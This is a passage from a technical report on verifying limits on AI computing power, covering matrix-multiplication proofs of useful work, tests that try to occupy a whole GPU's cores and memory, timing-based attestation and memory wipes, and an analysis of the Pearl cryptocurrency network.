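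The larger limitation for AI is that the "almost all parts" of a GPU that ProgPoW uses don't include the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in AI training. The designers also excluded floating-point arithmetic, because results can differ slightly between manufacturers' chips and every miner has to get exactly the same answer. A puzzle can therefore suit GPUs well enough to discourage special mining chips and still leave idle the part that matters most to an AI verifier.

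### Matrix multiplication as the puzzle

Komargodski and Weinstein use matrix multiplication as the proof of work. Multiplying large matrices takes up most of the time in training and running AI models, and they wanted a cryptocurrency whose miners could earn coins from AI computations they were already running. They first published the protocol in 2025 with Itamar Schen and presented it at the European Symposium on Algorithms in 2026.

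Basing the puzzle on matrix multiplication also suits a verifier. AI accelerators are already specialized for multiplying matrices, and several of the world's richest companies compete to make this cheaper, so a secret chip that does it 100,000 times as well is very unlikely. A machine that is good at this puzzle will usually be good at AI too, so the verifier would have needed to count it anyway.

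Computing the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications. If the proof were just a hash of the product, a prover that only wanted proofs could choose matrices full of zeros and skip the work. The protocol therefore adds random noise matrices *E* and *F* that depend on the verifier's challenge, and the prover multiplies *A* + *E* by *B* + *F*. If the noise is completely random, no choice of *A* and *B* makes this multiplication easier. But removing the noise from the answer takes two more full matrix multiplications, so a prover that wants the product of *A* and *B* does three times as much work as one that only wants proofs.

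Low-rank noise takes much less computation to remove. The protocol builds *E* by multiplying an *n*×*r* matrix by an *r*×*n* matrix, with *r* much smaller than *n*, and builds *F* the same way. Removing the noise then takes on the order of *n*²*r* steps, but a prover that sets *A* and *B* to zero can also find the final answer in about *n*²*r* steps. Komargodski and Weinstein solve this by hashing the intermediate results instead of the final one.

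The full protocol has five steps:

1. The prover hashes the challenge together with *A* and *B*. This commits it to the two matrices, because any change to them would produce a different hash.
2. From that hash the prover derives the thin random matrices, multiplies them to get *E* and *F*, and adds these to *A* and *B*.
3. The prover multiplies the two noisy matrices in tiles of *r* by *r* numbers. Each tile of the answer is a running sum of *n*/*r* smaller products, so the calculation passes through (*n*/*r*)³ intermediate tiles.
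4. The prover hashes each intermediate tile. If a hash falls below an agreed threshold, the prover has found a proof.
5. The prover subtracts *AF* + *E*(*B* + *F*) from the noisy answer, which leaves exactly *AB*.

With *n* = 8,192 and *r* = 64, one multiplication passes through about 2.1 million tiles, each of which gives one attempt. Larger matrices give proportionally more attempts, which is convenient when a workload mixes several sizes.

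The verifier repeats the calculation only for the attempts that succeed. In the basic version, a proof includes both matrices, which total about 335 megabytes for one of the layer sizes Komargodski and Weinstein tested. The prover can instead attach a SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that the verifier's check would have succeeded. A zero-knowledge SNARK would also keep the matrices secret, which matters if they contain a company's model.

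### The cost of making the work useful

The main theoretical result is that the protocol takes 1 + o(1) times as long as an ordinary multiplication, where o(1) is an overhead that shrinks towards zero as the matrices grow. Adding and removing the noise takes about six multiplications involving a thin matrix, each of which requires *r*/*n* of the work of a full one. For *r* = 64, this overhead is 4.7 per cent at *n* = 8,192 and 1.2 per cent at *n* = 32,768.

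Real chips also spend time on steps such as hashing and moving data in and out of memory. Komargodski and Weinstein timed the complete protocol on matrix sizes from two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The protocol was between 7.8 and 34.3 per cent slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication.

Low overhead matters because a prover that doesn't need the result can skip part of the work. The simplest useful-work proof would do the useful task and then solve a separate hash puzzle that takes equally long. A prover that skipped the task would get the same proofs with half the work. In the matrix protocol, such a prover can skip only the last step, removing the noise, which took roughly 7 to 14 per cent of the time in the published measurements. It could then make attempts about 8 to 16 per cent faster than a prover that needs the result.

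A verifier should therefore calculate the chips' maximum puzzle rate without the last step. But then a prover that does only useful, permitted multiplications will appear to have 7 to 14 per cent of its capacity spare. That gap is much too large for the stricter agreements in the earlier table. Komargodski and Weinstein sketch a variant that rotates the matrices randomly so that the noise cancels by itself and there is no last step to skip. It works only for high-rank matrices and relies on a subtler assumption, and they leave most of its analysis to future work.

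### The hardness assumption

Komargodski and Weinstein assume that when the two matrices are random and have rank *r*, no algorithm can find all the intermediate tiles substantially faster than the best known method, but nobody has proved this.

They believe this because any single tile of the noise looks completely random. Finding one intermediate result therefore requires multiplying two random *r* by *r* tiles, and nobody knows a shortcut for that. The tiles are related to one another, because a small number of random values determines all of them, but Komargodski and Weinstein conjecture that exploiting these relations means solving systems of equations, which is as hard as doing the multiplication. They also tried the most obvious shortcut, which is to do the running sums on the small inner matrices and expand them afterwards. It takes as long as the ordinary method, because the prover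 has to expand a new sum at each of the *n*/*r* stages.

Even if the assumption is true, it is weaker than a verifier needs. It describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, but only up to a constant factor. The formal definition limits a dishonest prover's chance of success to a fixed number *C* times its share of the honest prover's work. A prover that does half the work gets at most half the proofs if *C* is 1, but might get all of them if *C* is 2. Komargodski and Weinstein conjecture that no prover can gain a significant advantage, but they don't prove a value for *C*, and the example cluster left room for an error of only about 0.3 per cent under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

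This uncertainty matters less for a cryptocurrency than for an arms-control agreement. If every miner can use a shortcut, each miner's share of the coins stays the same and the network makes its puzzle harder. But someone verifying AI hardware has to convert proofs into an absolute amount of computation, so a shortcut changes the estimate even if every prover uses it.

In theory, the ordinary method is also not the fastest. For tiles whose side is *n*<sup>0.3</sup>, known algorithms can find all the intermediate results in about *n*<sup>2.7</sup> steps instead of *n*³. At *n* = 8,192, that would be about 15 times faster if every step took the same time. Komargodski and Weinstein point out that these algorithms have large hidden constants or need far more memory traffic, so the ordinary method is still the fastest in practice for realistic sizes. They are very probably right, but that is an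 engineering judgement, and the hardness assumption does not rule out the faster methods.

The protocol also works only with exact arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation, so subtracting the noise would not recover *AB* exactly. The benchmarks use 8-bit integers, which are common for running finished models. Large training runs, however, mostly use floating-point numbers. Komargodski and Weinstein list a floating-point version as an open problem.

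### Shortcuts that came later

Bitcoin's proof of work is the most heavily used in the world, yet a shortcut in it took seven years to become public. In 2016 Timo Hanke published AsicBoost, a method that speeds up mining by about 20 per cent. Bitcoin miners hash 80 bytes of data with SHA-256, which reads its input in 64-byte blocks, so the data takes up two blocks. Before mixing in a block, SHA-256 expands it in a calculation that depends on that block alone. AsicBoost prepares several inputs with different first blocks but the same second block, then expands the second block once for all of them.

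AsicBoost exploited the way Bitcoin arranges the input to SHA-256, not a weakness in SHA-256 itself. A verifier could avoid the problem by fitting the whole input into one block. Outsiders also could not see who was using AsicBoost, which should worry a verifier more. In 2017 the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell reported finding a hidden form of the method in a mining chip. Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, then confirmed that its chips supported AsicBoost but denied having used it on the live network. The hidden form produces proofs that look like any others, so nobody could tell from the proofs whether Bitmain had used it.

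Matrix multiplication has a much longer history of improvements, with little effect on practice so far. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to large *n* by *n* matrices, his method reduces the exponent of *n* in the operation count from 3 to about 2.81. The record that Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein cite is 2.371339, down from 2.371552. At *n* = 8,192 that last improvement reduces the number of operations by about 0.2 per cent, ignoring constant factors, which are so large that both algorithms are unusable.

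Small improvements to small multiplications are more relevant to the protocol. A prover can't apply Strassen's method to the whole product, because that would skip the intermediate tiles the proof requires. It could use the method to multiply each pair of tiles, where one round removes an eighth of the multiplications but requires extra additions. This may not help on chips with dedicated matrix units. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's method require. A verifier would have to keep track of such results and test them on the declared chips.

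In 2017, Ball, Rosen, Sabin and Vasudevan built proofs of work with a stronger theoretical basis than the matrix protocol, using three problems that theorists had long studied and believed to be hard. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, Orthogonal Vectors asks whether a list of vectors contains two at right angles, and the third problem is to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Ball and his colleagues at first called their proofs useful, but a prover had to solve many instances of a problem to show that it had solved one, and they later withdrew that description.

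The standard method for 3SUM takes about *n*² steps on a list of *n* numbers, and the standard method for shortest paths takes about *n*³ steps on a network of *n* points. Theorists conjectured that no algorithm could reduce either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both conjectures, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches without success. The result does not affect Orthogonal Vectors, so that part of the theoretical foundation is unchanged.

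In practice the speed-up is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by about 1.6 per cent, even ignoring hidden constants that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". Also ignoring those constants, the new 3SUM algorithm would halve the number of steps only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. A verifier that relied on 3SUM puzzles today would not have to change its figures, but it would no longer have a theoretical reason to expect them to stay correct. Alman and Vassilevska Williams think the exponents can probably fall further.

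The new algorithm saves time by skipping the parts of a matrix product that aren't needed. That does not obviously help against the matrix protocol, where every intermediate tile gives the prover an attempt, so the prover wants to compute them all. But the assumption about intermediate tiles dates from 2025 and has had far less scrutiny than the 3SUM conjecture, which lasted about three decades while many people tried to break it. AI systems can also now do much of the searching for a flaw.

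Hash functions have survived more attacks than any of these problems. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but they said the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. One of those standards is a signature scheme that depends entirely on hash functions such as SHA-256, so the findings probably do not include a serious break of SHA-256. A saving like AsicBoost's could still exist, since computing a hash with 20 per cent less work would not endanger any signature.

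## Laboratory tests: can a challenge occupy a whole GPU?

The limit on spare compute holds only if the challenge leaves no useful part of the chip free. Several groups have tried to fill a processor or its memory with a challenge and measured the results.

### The parts of a GPU

NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has 108 processors called streaming multiprocessors. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes the layout. Each multiprocessor has 64 general cores for floating-point numbers, 64 for integers, and separate tensor cores that multiply small matrices. Its registers, tiny and very fast memory, hold the numbers it is working on. All the multiprocessors share 40 GB of slower memory, and links connect the chip to the host computer and to other GPUs.

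Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which matrix multiplication, which runs on the tensor cores, accounts for over 90 per cent of a language model's floating-point operations. A SHA-256 puzzle runs on the general cores and leaves the tensor cores and nearly all of the 40 GB of memory unused.

But another program can't always use an idle tensor core. An A100 multiprocessor can start at most four instructions per clock cycle, and the tensor cores need some of those slots. A challenge that filled every slot would shut out other programs even if it never used the tensor cores. A challenge could therefore occupy a GPU in at least three ways: saturating the tensor cores, using all the instruction slots, or filling the memory.

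### Three puzzles that compete with a language model

Monfared and colleagues tested four kinds of challenge, three of which keep the GPU calculating constantly. They ran the tests on the T4, a small GPU for running trained models, and the much larger H100.

The first test used a hash puzzle based on Argon2. Many threads ran in parallel on a T4, each with 1 MB of memory. Over 1,000 solutions, the solving times followed the exponential distribution that theory predicts. The researchers then collected 300 solutions each with nothing else on the GPU, with a small language model taking up 2 GB, and with a larger one taking up 9 GB. The small model slowed the puzzle moderately, and the larger one slowed it more.

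Solving times for this kind of puzzle vary so much that small slowdowns are hard to detect. With 300 solutions, the average has a standard error of about 6 per cent. To detect a 5 per cent slowdown at three standard errors, a verifier would need about 3,600 solutions.

A verifiable delay function has much less of this problem. It is a calculation whose steps must happen in order, here repeatedly squaring a very large number, so extra cores cannot speed up a single chain. Monfared and colleagues ran 256 chains side by side on the T4. The times were far more consistent than for the hash puzzle and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. Language models slowed this challenge too, and the slowdown depended on how much they used the general cores. The squaring runs entirely on those cores, so a workload that mainly uses the tensor cores would slow it less.

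The matrix puzzle uses the tensor cores directly. The H100 had to multiply random matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. One such product takes about 70 trillion operations, or roughly 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak speed. To check whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B* without repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random vector *x* and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, which takes only three matrix-vector multiplications. A wrong product passes one check at most half the time, so it would pass all five rounds used in the experiment at most once in 32 times. Models that made heavy use of the tensor cores slowed this puzzle the most.

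All three results show that a language model and a puzzle interfere with each other, but a verifier needs to know how much other work the chip can do while still producing its full quota of proofs. Suppose a GPU can make 100 proofs a minute or generate 1,000 words a second when it does only one of these tasks. If it can make 80 proofs a minute and generate 600 words a second when it does both, it is working at 80 per cent of its first rate and 60 per cent of its second. These add up to 140 per cent, so the puzzle on its own must leave part of the GPU idle. Monfared and colleagues measured the slowdown in puzzle answers and the language model's lost speed in separate experiments and did not add them up in this way. The language model kept running alongside every puzzle.

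The tests also used only finished models answering prompts as competing workloads. Most proposed agreements would forbid training, which uses a GPU's parts in different proportions. Generating text often leaves the tensor cores waiting for data from memory, while training usually keeps them much busier. I therefore expect training to conflict more with the matrix puzzle, but nobody seems to have measured this.

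### The memory-residency test

The fourth challenge, which is sent only occasionally, requires a hash of random data stored in the GPU's memory. Monfared and colleagues used a 60 GB block on an 80 GB H100 and sent challenges at random moments up to two minutes apart. They compared the answers when the block was in the GPU's own memory and when it was in the host computer's memory and had to reach the GPU over a much slower link.

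Across 550 measurements, the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds and did not overlap. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too large to fit beside the block, so it pushed part of the data out and visibly delayed the answers. The difference remained detectable when the researchers ran the test remotely and when they loaded the data in advance.

The results are clear, but the main comparison is between a block that is entirely in place and one that is entirely elsewhere. A prover might move only a small part of it. If the delay is proportional to the amount moved, moving 3 GB would add about 18 milliseconds, since moving 60 GB adds 350. Whether a verifier could detect that depends on how much answer times vary and what time limit the verifier sets. Monfared and colleagues leave the choice of limits to future work and give no false-positive or false-negative rates for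 any of the four challenges. They describe their measurements as heuristic indicators and do not claim full resistance to an adversary.

Even a perfect result would leave 20 GB free on each H100. This restricts a single GPU seriously but a cluster much less, because a training run can spread a model over many chips. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and the other numbers the training method keeps. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so it would need about 10.7 terabytes, or the free memory of about 540 H100s. A real run would need more memory for intermediate results, but 540 chips is about half a per cent of the 100,000-chip example cluster.

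The four challenges also place very different demands on a GPU. Monfared and colleagues compared them over ten minutes while language models ran. The three puzzles slowed the language models, raised power consumption and used extra memory. The residency test used almost no extra power, but it occupied 60 GB of memory. A company serving a large model would have to spread it over several times as many GPUs, which could make the test expensive.

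### Filling almost all the memory

The memory-exhaustion scheme described earlier fills 99 per cent of the memory, so it would leave much less room. In its simplest form, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory and later asks for all of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so the prover has to store every bit. But the scheme's rough estimate for the link between an H100 and the verifier is only 0.1 GB a second. At that speed, sending 100 GB takes about 17 minutes each way.

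In the faster form, the prover fills the memory by slowly expanding a string of only 100 bits. Each challenge then has three steps:

1. The verifier sends a new string of 100 bits, which the prover expands to the same length of 99 GB with SHA-256, this time quickly.
2. The prover compares the two long strings position by position, counts the places where both have a 1, and answers whether the count is odd or even.
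3. The verifier rejects a wrong answer, or one that takes more than twice as long as an honest prover should need. It then sends another challenge.

A prover could guess a single answer correctly half the time, but it would guess 20 in a row correctly only about once in a million attempts. The scheme also assumes that the slow calculation has no shortcut.

Step 1 requires about 3.1 billion hashes. At 15 billion a second, the rate in the password tests on an H200, this takes about 0.2 seconds. Reading 99 GB from the GPU's memory takes about 0.03 seconds. The general cores are therefore busy nearly all the time, but the tensor cores are idle. The scheme relies on the lack of free memory, and perhaps of free instruction slots, to stop anyone from using the tensor cores.

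The host computer could help the GPU pass a challenge. At the scheme's figure of 10 GB a second, the link between the GPU and the disk could carry about 4 GB within a deadline of 0.4 seconds, so the verifier can be sure of only about 95 per cent of the GPU's memory, not 99. The host's CPU could also do some of the hashing. On the same rough figures, the GPU's general cores are about 30 times as fast as a ten-core CPU, so the CPU could take over about 3 per cent of the work. The tensor cores are about 3,000 times as fast as that CPU, so a challenge based on matrix multiplication would make the CPU's help negligible. It would also occupy the tensor cores, but nobody has designed such a challenge for this scheme.

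The scheme's security argument covers one simplified computer and does not extend to several GPUs that can help one another. It also applies only to a machine that is supposed to be idle, and switching off that machine's chips would be simpler. A more ambitious version would let the GPU run one permitted program in the memory that the challenge fills. That version depends on program obfuscation, which hides how a program works from the computer running it. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for this, and the security of this version is only a conjecture.

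### A first test of memory wiping

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has built something similar and tested it on real machines. The firm's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to show that a computer has overwritten everything it had stored. The prover fills its memory with data that the verifier has specified. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations, with a deadline too short for the prover to recalculate them. If the data fills all the memory, nothing from before the wipe can remain.

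Amodo Design considered sending the data over the network, but a full rack of current machines stores about 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours to send on a fast link. Instead, the prover generates the data from a short starting value. Each entry is a hash of several earlier entries, arranged so that recalculating a missing entry takes at least a known number of hashes. The verifier can compute the entries it plans to ask for without storing the rest.

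Many of the entries are too easy to recalculate, so the prover cannot use them to fill the memory. In one calculation for 130 GiB of memory, the prover had to compute about 2,000 hashes for every one it kept, which would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into smaller blocks makes this much faster. Scaling up from measurements on a machine with H200 GPUs, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one compute tray of a GB200, a recent NVIDIA system, would take 43 minutes with smaller blocks, excluding the tray's disks. The 43 minutes comes from a corrected analysis, because the firm's first published results left out part of the security requirement.

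Disks are much slower. A 1-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB a second averaged 160 and took over an hour and a half to fill. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might help, and Amodo Design is also considering data centres that keep disks away from the compute trays.

As with work proofs, the deadline depends on an estimate of the prover's speed. Amodo Design allowed 1 millisecond for an answer. It measured the CPU at 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 per millisecond, and chose an arrangement in which recalculating an entry takes at least 65,536 hashes. The test would therefore stop being reliable if the prover could hash 1.6 times as fast as Amodo Design's program. A larger margin would make the wipe slower.

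The whole system also has to be full at once, or data could move from one device to another ahead of the wipe. Some memory always remains unwiped because the computer needs an operating system and drivers to run the wipe. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, Amodo Design wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory. The firm aims to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped on large systems but has not yet demonstrated this.

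A wipe limits what a machine can store. A training run has to preserve its partly trained model, so a hidden run would lose its progress unless a copy survived somewhere else. But a wipe does not limit how much the GPU can compute before the next one. A 43-minute wipe takes up 3 per cent of the machine's time if it runs once a day, and 36 per cent if it runs every two hours. The verifier therefore has to choose between long unsupervised periods and a large loss of useful computing time.

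### Timing a checksum

Software attestation is an older method that tries to occupy the whole processor for a short time. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the processor computes a checksum of the checking program itself. A modified program must run extra instructions to produce the right answer, which should cause a measurable delay. This works only if the original program leaves no free instruction slots where the extra instructions could run without slowing it down. A program that leaves no free slots is also close to what a verifier of spare compute needs.

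*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk et al., 2005) built such a checksum for an Intel Pentium 4 processor. The best tampering method known to the researchers added 0.6 clock cycles to each round, far too little to notice over a network whose delays vary by up to a quarter of a millisecond. But the extra cycles accumulate, while the network delay occurs only once. To detect tampering, the verifier needs more than *ca*/*o* rounds, where *c* is the processor's clock speed, *a* is the time an adversary could gain from a faster network, and *o* is the number of extra cycles per round. For this processor, that was about 1.2 million rounds. *Pioneer* used 2.5 million, which took about 49 milliseconds.

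They tested the system every two minutes for two hours at each of two places on their local network. It detected the tampered program every time. At one place, it wrongly rejected the honest program in 5 of 60 tests because network delay varied.

Seshadri and colleagues could not prove that their program was the fastest possible. They also tested for free capacity by inserting an instruction that does nothing and checking whether the program slowed down. At some places in the code it did not, so the processor still had empty slots. A few empty slots are acceptable for detecting tampering, as long as there are too few to fit the extra instructions that tampering would add. But every empty slot counts toward the spare compute that a verifier is trying to limit.

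SAGE applies the same idea to the A100. Ivanov and colleagues wrote the checksum directly in the chip's own instructions because NVIDIA's tools did not produce fast enough code. Their version was about 230 per cent faster than the same calculation compiled with NVIDIA's highest optimization setting. A verifier who timed only the compiled program would have underestimated the chip's speed by more than half.

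The best version of the checksum ran for 0.494 seconds and used 99 per cent of the available instruction slots and all the registers. Adding one do-nothing instruction to the 428 in the main loop raised the average time to 0.498 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the time limit at 0.4964 seconds. The fastest run with the extra instruction took 0.4966 seconds, so they could detect the change, but only by 0.0002 seconds. About one honest run in 200 would also exceed the limit. The verifier can repeat the test, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce about 500 false alarms per round.

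The remaining 1 per cent of instruction slots could in principle supply about 8 per cent of an A100's peak matrix arithmetic. The chip can start about 610 billion instructions a second. The largest matrix instructions each perform 4,096 operations, so the chip needs only about 76 billion of them a second to reach its peak of 312 trillion operations a second. The lack of free registers would probably prevent most of this extra arithmetic, but the 99 per cent figure alone doesn't limit spare compute to 1 per cent.

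That version also does not protect against running a modified copy of the program from elsewhere in memory. The protected version rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs, and it uses only 75 per cent of the slots because the GPU cannot load the changed instructions quickly enough. Ivanov and colleagues raised this to 100 per cent by adding an inner loop, but checking the answer then took too long to be practical.

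Checking is a problem for all the versions. The verifier of a SAGE checksum has to repeat the whole calculation, unlike the verifier of a proof of work, and a CPU does this more slowly than a GPU. The 0.494-second run took 21.6 seconds to check on a server with two AMD processors. To test one GPU continuously, a verifier would need about 44 such servers, or a trusted GPU of its own.

SAGE's checksum also covers very little memory, about half a megabyte of the 40 GB on the A100 used in the experiments. A forbidden model could stay in the rest, although the GPU could hardly work on it during the test. After the test, SAGE starts a program that the verifier has chosen and protects it while it runs. The assurance ends when that program finishes, so the verifier has to repeat the test before starting another program (Ivanov et al., *SAGE*, 2022 preprint).

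The biggest obstacle to using SAGE in an AI agreement is that Ivanov and colleagues designed it to protect a machine's owner from a remote attacker who can change the software, whereas under an agreement the verifier doesn't trust the owner. They also assume that the verifier knows the exact hardware and clock speed, that the hardware has no undocumented features, and that the verifier's own program runs safely in a protected area of the host's CPU. Monfared and colleagues avoid relying on this kind of protected area because, they point out, researchers have repeatedly broken it.

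### Showing which chip answered

Timing tests also give some evidence for hardware binding, because an answer from far away arrives late. *Pioneer* assumes that the processor can communicate only with the verifier during the test, for example because a single cable connects the two. The SAGE preprint proposes testing the fastest GPU in a machine first, so that no faster one can help it. It relies on network delay to guard against help from other machines.

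The time limit in the published SAGE measurements would do little to exclude other GPUs. It was about 2.3 milliseconds longer than the average run, which is enough time for a signal in optical fibre to travel more than 200 km and back. A shorter checksum could allow a tighter limit. But Amodo Design notes that high-speed equipment in a data centre adds only microseconds, so distinguishing one GPU from an identical one in the next rack would take timing about a thousand times as precise. A verifier could instead test all the declared GPUs at once, so that none is free to answer for another, but this would not exclude undeclared GPUs nearby.

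The rounding fingerprint that Monfared and colleagues propose identifies only the model of GPU. To produce it, the chip runs a fixed series of matrix calculations with the data arranged in several ways. It then turns the pattern of rounding differences into a key for scrambling the block of data in the residency test. A different model of GPU would produce the wrong key and therefore the wrong answers.

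Recent GPUs also have a more direct way to identify themselves. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, the manufacturer burns a unique secret key into every H100, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. The chip can use its key to sign a report about itself, and timing and rounding errors cannot replace this signed report. But NVIDIA says the report is typically checked only once, at startup, so the check shows which chip was present but not what it did afterwards. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the system also needs a protected environment on the host's CPU. The next step would be for each chip to sign its own work proofs, but a verifier would then have to trust that nobody had extracted the key.

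### What the tests have filled so far

The table compares the tests that researchers have run on real hardware. The durations come from the experiments, except the one for wiping a GB200 tray, which is an estimate.

| Test | Hardware | What it occupied | Duration | What remained free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-hard puzzle | T4 | A share of the general cores and memory | 10 minutes | Enough for a language model to keep running |
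| Delay function | T4 | A share of the general cores | 10 minutes | Enough for a language model to keep running |
| Matrix puzzle | H100 | A share of the tensor cores | 10 minutes | Enough for a language model to keep running |
| Residency test | H100 | 60 GB of memory | 10 minutes | 20 GB of memory and most computing time |
| SAGE, fastest version | A100 | 99% of instruction slots and all registers | 0.5 seconds | Nearly all of the 40 GB of memory |
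| SAGE, with inner loop | A100 | 100% of instruction slots | 12.4 seconds | Nearly all of the 40 GB of memory |
| Memory wipe | H200 machine, scaled to a GB200 tray | Nearly all memory except disks | 43 minutes | All computing time between wipes |

In these experiments, researchers filled nearly all of a GPU's instruction slots for a few seconds and most of its memory for some minutes. No experiment filled the tensor cores, instruction slots and memory of one GPU at the same time. None lasted for days or covered a large cluster, whereas the 90-day example involves 100,000 chips.

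A continuous matrix puzzle that reads from a nearly full memory looks like the most promising combination. It would use the hardware that training needs most and leave little memory for another model. Researchers could measure the capacity it leaves free by running it at its highest rate, adding a real training run on the same GPU, and recording how much training the chip can do before it misses the puzzle's quota. This would give a verifier a number to use in the subtraction, which existing tests do not provide.

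For now, designers of verification systems mostly treat these methods as optional. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies mainly on recording network traffic and lists "memory pinging" as a possible addition. More demanding tests may come from Lucid Computing, a startup that runs racks of H100 servers as a testbed for verification methods. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that a government-funded team is trying to defeat the methods on this testbed. The team has authority over the test plan and publishes its results even when a method fails, according to the report.

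## Observation of a live network: Pearl

Pearl is a cryptocurrency that rewards the matrix-multiplication proofs described earlier. Omri Weinstein, one of the protocol's inventors, runs the company behind it. Since Pearl launched in spring 2026, people have connected thousands of machines that nobody has inspected. The machines all send valid proofs, and outsiders have tried to work out what hardware the miners own and what it is computing. An AI verifier would have a similar task, although its prover would have declared some of the hardware.

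Pearl's selling point is that miners can earn coins from AI work they are already doing. In May the cloud provider Together AI announced a partnership with Pearl's company. Arora, Cases and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Together AI and Pearl Research Labs Team Up to Reduce the Cost* that the proofs come from multiplications that training and inference perform anyway. A month later, Basu (2026) reported in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* that the network was producing no useful AI computation.

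### What the checker tests

A Pearl miner chooses two matrices of whole numbers between −64 and 64 and runs them through the protocol. When the hash of an intermediate tile is low enough, the miner submits a proof, and a checking program tests four things:

1. The matrix entries are between −64 and 64.
2. The entries used for the tile belong to the matrices that the miner committed to.
3. Repeating the calculation for that tile gives the same result.
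4. The hash of the result meets the difficulty target.

None of these tests shows where the matrices came from, so they could be part of a language model serving a customer or just random numbers. Komargodski and Weinstein intended this. They call a task useful if someone would pay for the result, and they let the prover choose the task. Pearl's own sample mining code fills both matrices with random numbers.

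Each tile has the same chance of success whatever the matrices contain. This helps a verifier count work, because a prover cannot get extra proofs by choosing easy matrices. But Basu points out that this equal chance also prevents the network from rewarding useful matrices more than random ones.

People who read the blockchain see even less than the checking program does. Each block contains only a zero-knowledge certificate, which keeps the matrices secret. According to alphamine-tech's *What is Pearl?*, a guide from the makers of a popular mining program, the certificate is about 60 kilobytes.

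### Mining with random numbers

Basu wrote a mining program that uses only random matrices and runs no AI model. At a very low difficulty, all 20 of its proofs passed Pearl's checking program on a local machine. Twenty successes alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. The checking program itself is better evidence, because it contains no test of where the matrices came from that random ones could fail.

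Basu then tried the program on the live network through a mining pool, a group of miners who combine their work and divide the rewards. A pool measures each member's contribution by collecting shares, which are proofs that meet an easier target than a full block. The pool accepted 44 shares from Basu's program, of which 3 came from an NVIDIA RTX 3090 gaming card and 41 from an AMD MI300X data-centre GPU. Basu only measured speed on a CPU and an Apple chip and submitted no shares from them, although the paper's abstract lists them among the sources of the 44 shares.

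These speeds can help a verifier estimate the capacity of undeclared hardware. The MI300X tried 10.6 million tiles a second, the RTX 3090 2.85 million, the Apple M2 about 21,700, and an eight-core server CPU 1,283. Ordinary servers therefore seem to matter much less here than with the memory-hard puzzle, where one server processor kept up with eight GPUs. The real gap between the CPU and the GPUs is probably smaller, because the CPU version used a general-purpose Python library that is slow at this kind of arithmetic.

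The GPU figures also depend on the mining program. The standard one, alpha-miner, tried 3.29 million tiles a second on an RTX 3090, 15 per cent more than Basu's program. A verifier that took Basu's figure as the card's maximum would miss 13 per cent of its capacity. The MI300X may have even more room for improvement. Its rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic is about nine times that of the RTX 3090, but it tried only 3.7 times as many tiles with Basu's programs.

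### Statistics of the matrices

A checker might try to tell random numbers from AI models by their statistics, which usually differ. Basu compared about 4 billion evenly spread random numbers with as many simulated neural network weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Kurtosis, which measures how often values fall far from the average, was 1.79 for the random numbers and 3.33 for the simulated weights, so a simple threshold would separate them.

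The threshold fails if someone generates random numbers with a more suitable distribution. Basu also tested numbers from a bell curve, which take almost no extra computation to generate, and measured a kurtosis of 2.97. A stricter test could distinguish 2.97 from 3.33, since one matrix of the size Basu used contains over 4 million values. But random numbers can match other published statistics too. Basu suggests looking for patterns specific to each layer of a model, though a checker with very detailed rules might reject genuine models.

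Even a perfect test of this kind would not show what the work was for. A miner could download a real model, multiply its weights by meaningless inputs and discard the results. Unlike Pearl's investors, an AI verifier would be reassured to learn that the matrices were random, since the matrices in a forbidden training run would look like those of a real model.

### The standard mining program

To find out what miners run, Basu searched the alpha-miner program for readable text. It contained 4,803 pieces of text related to mining and matrix multiplication and none related to common AI software. One piece, "matrix_seed", suggests that the program generates its matrices from a random starting value. Basu also ran the program for about eight hours on rented RTX 3090s. The pool accepted 10,683 shares and paid 1.2477 coins.

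During mining, the program used between 2.7 and 3.7 GB of memory and less than 30 per cent of the memory bandwidth. Basu estimates that running a language model with matrices this large would take 16 to 40 GB. The text search is weak evidence by itself because, as Basu acknowledges, programmers can remove or disguise text. The low memory use makes the conclusion much more convincing, at least for this version of the program, although a small model could still fit in that much memory.

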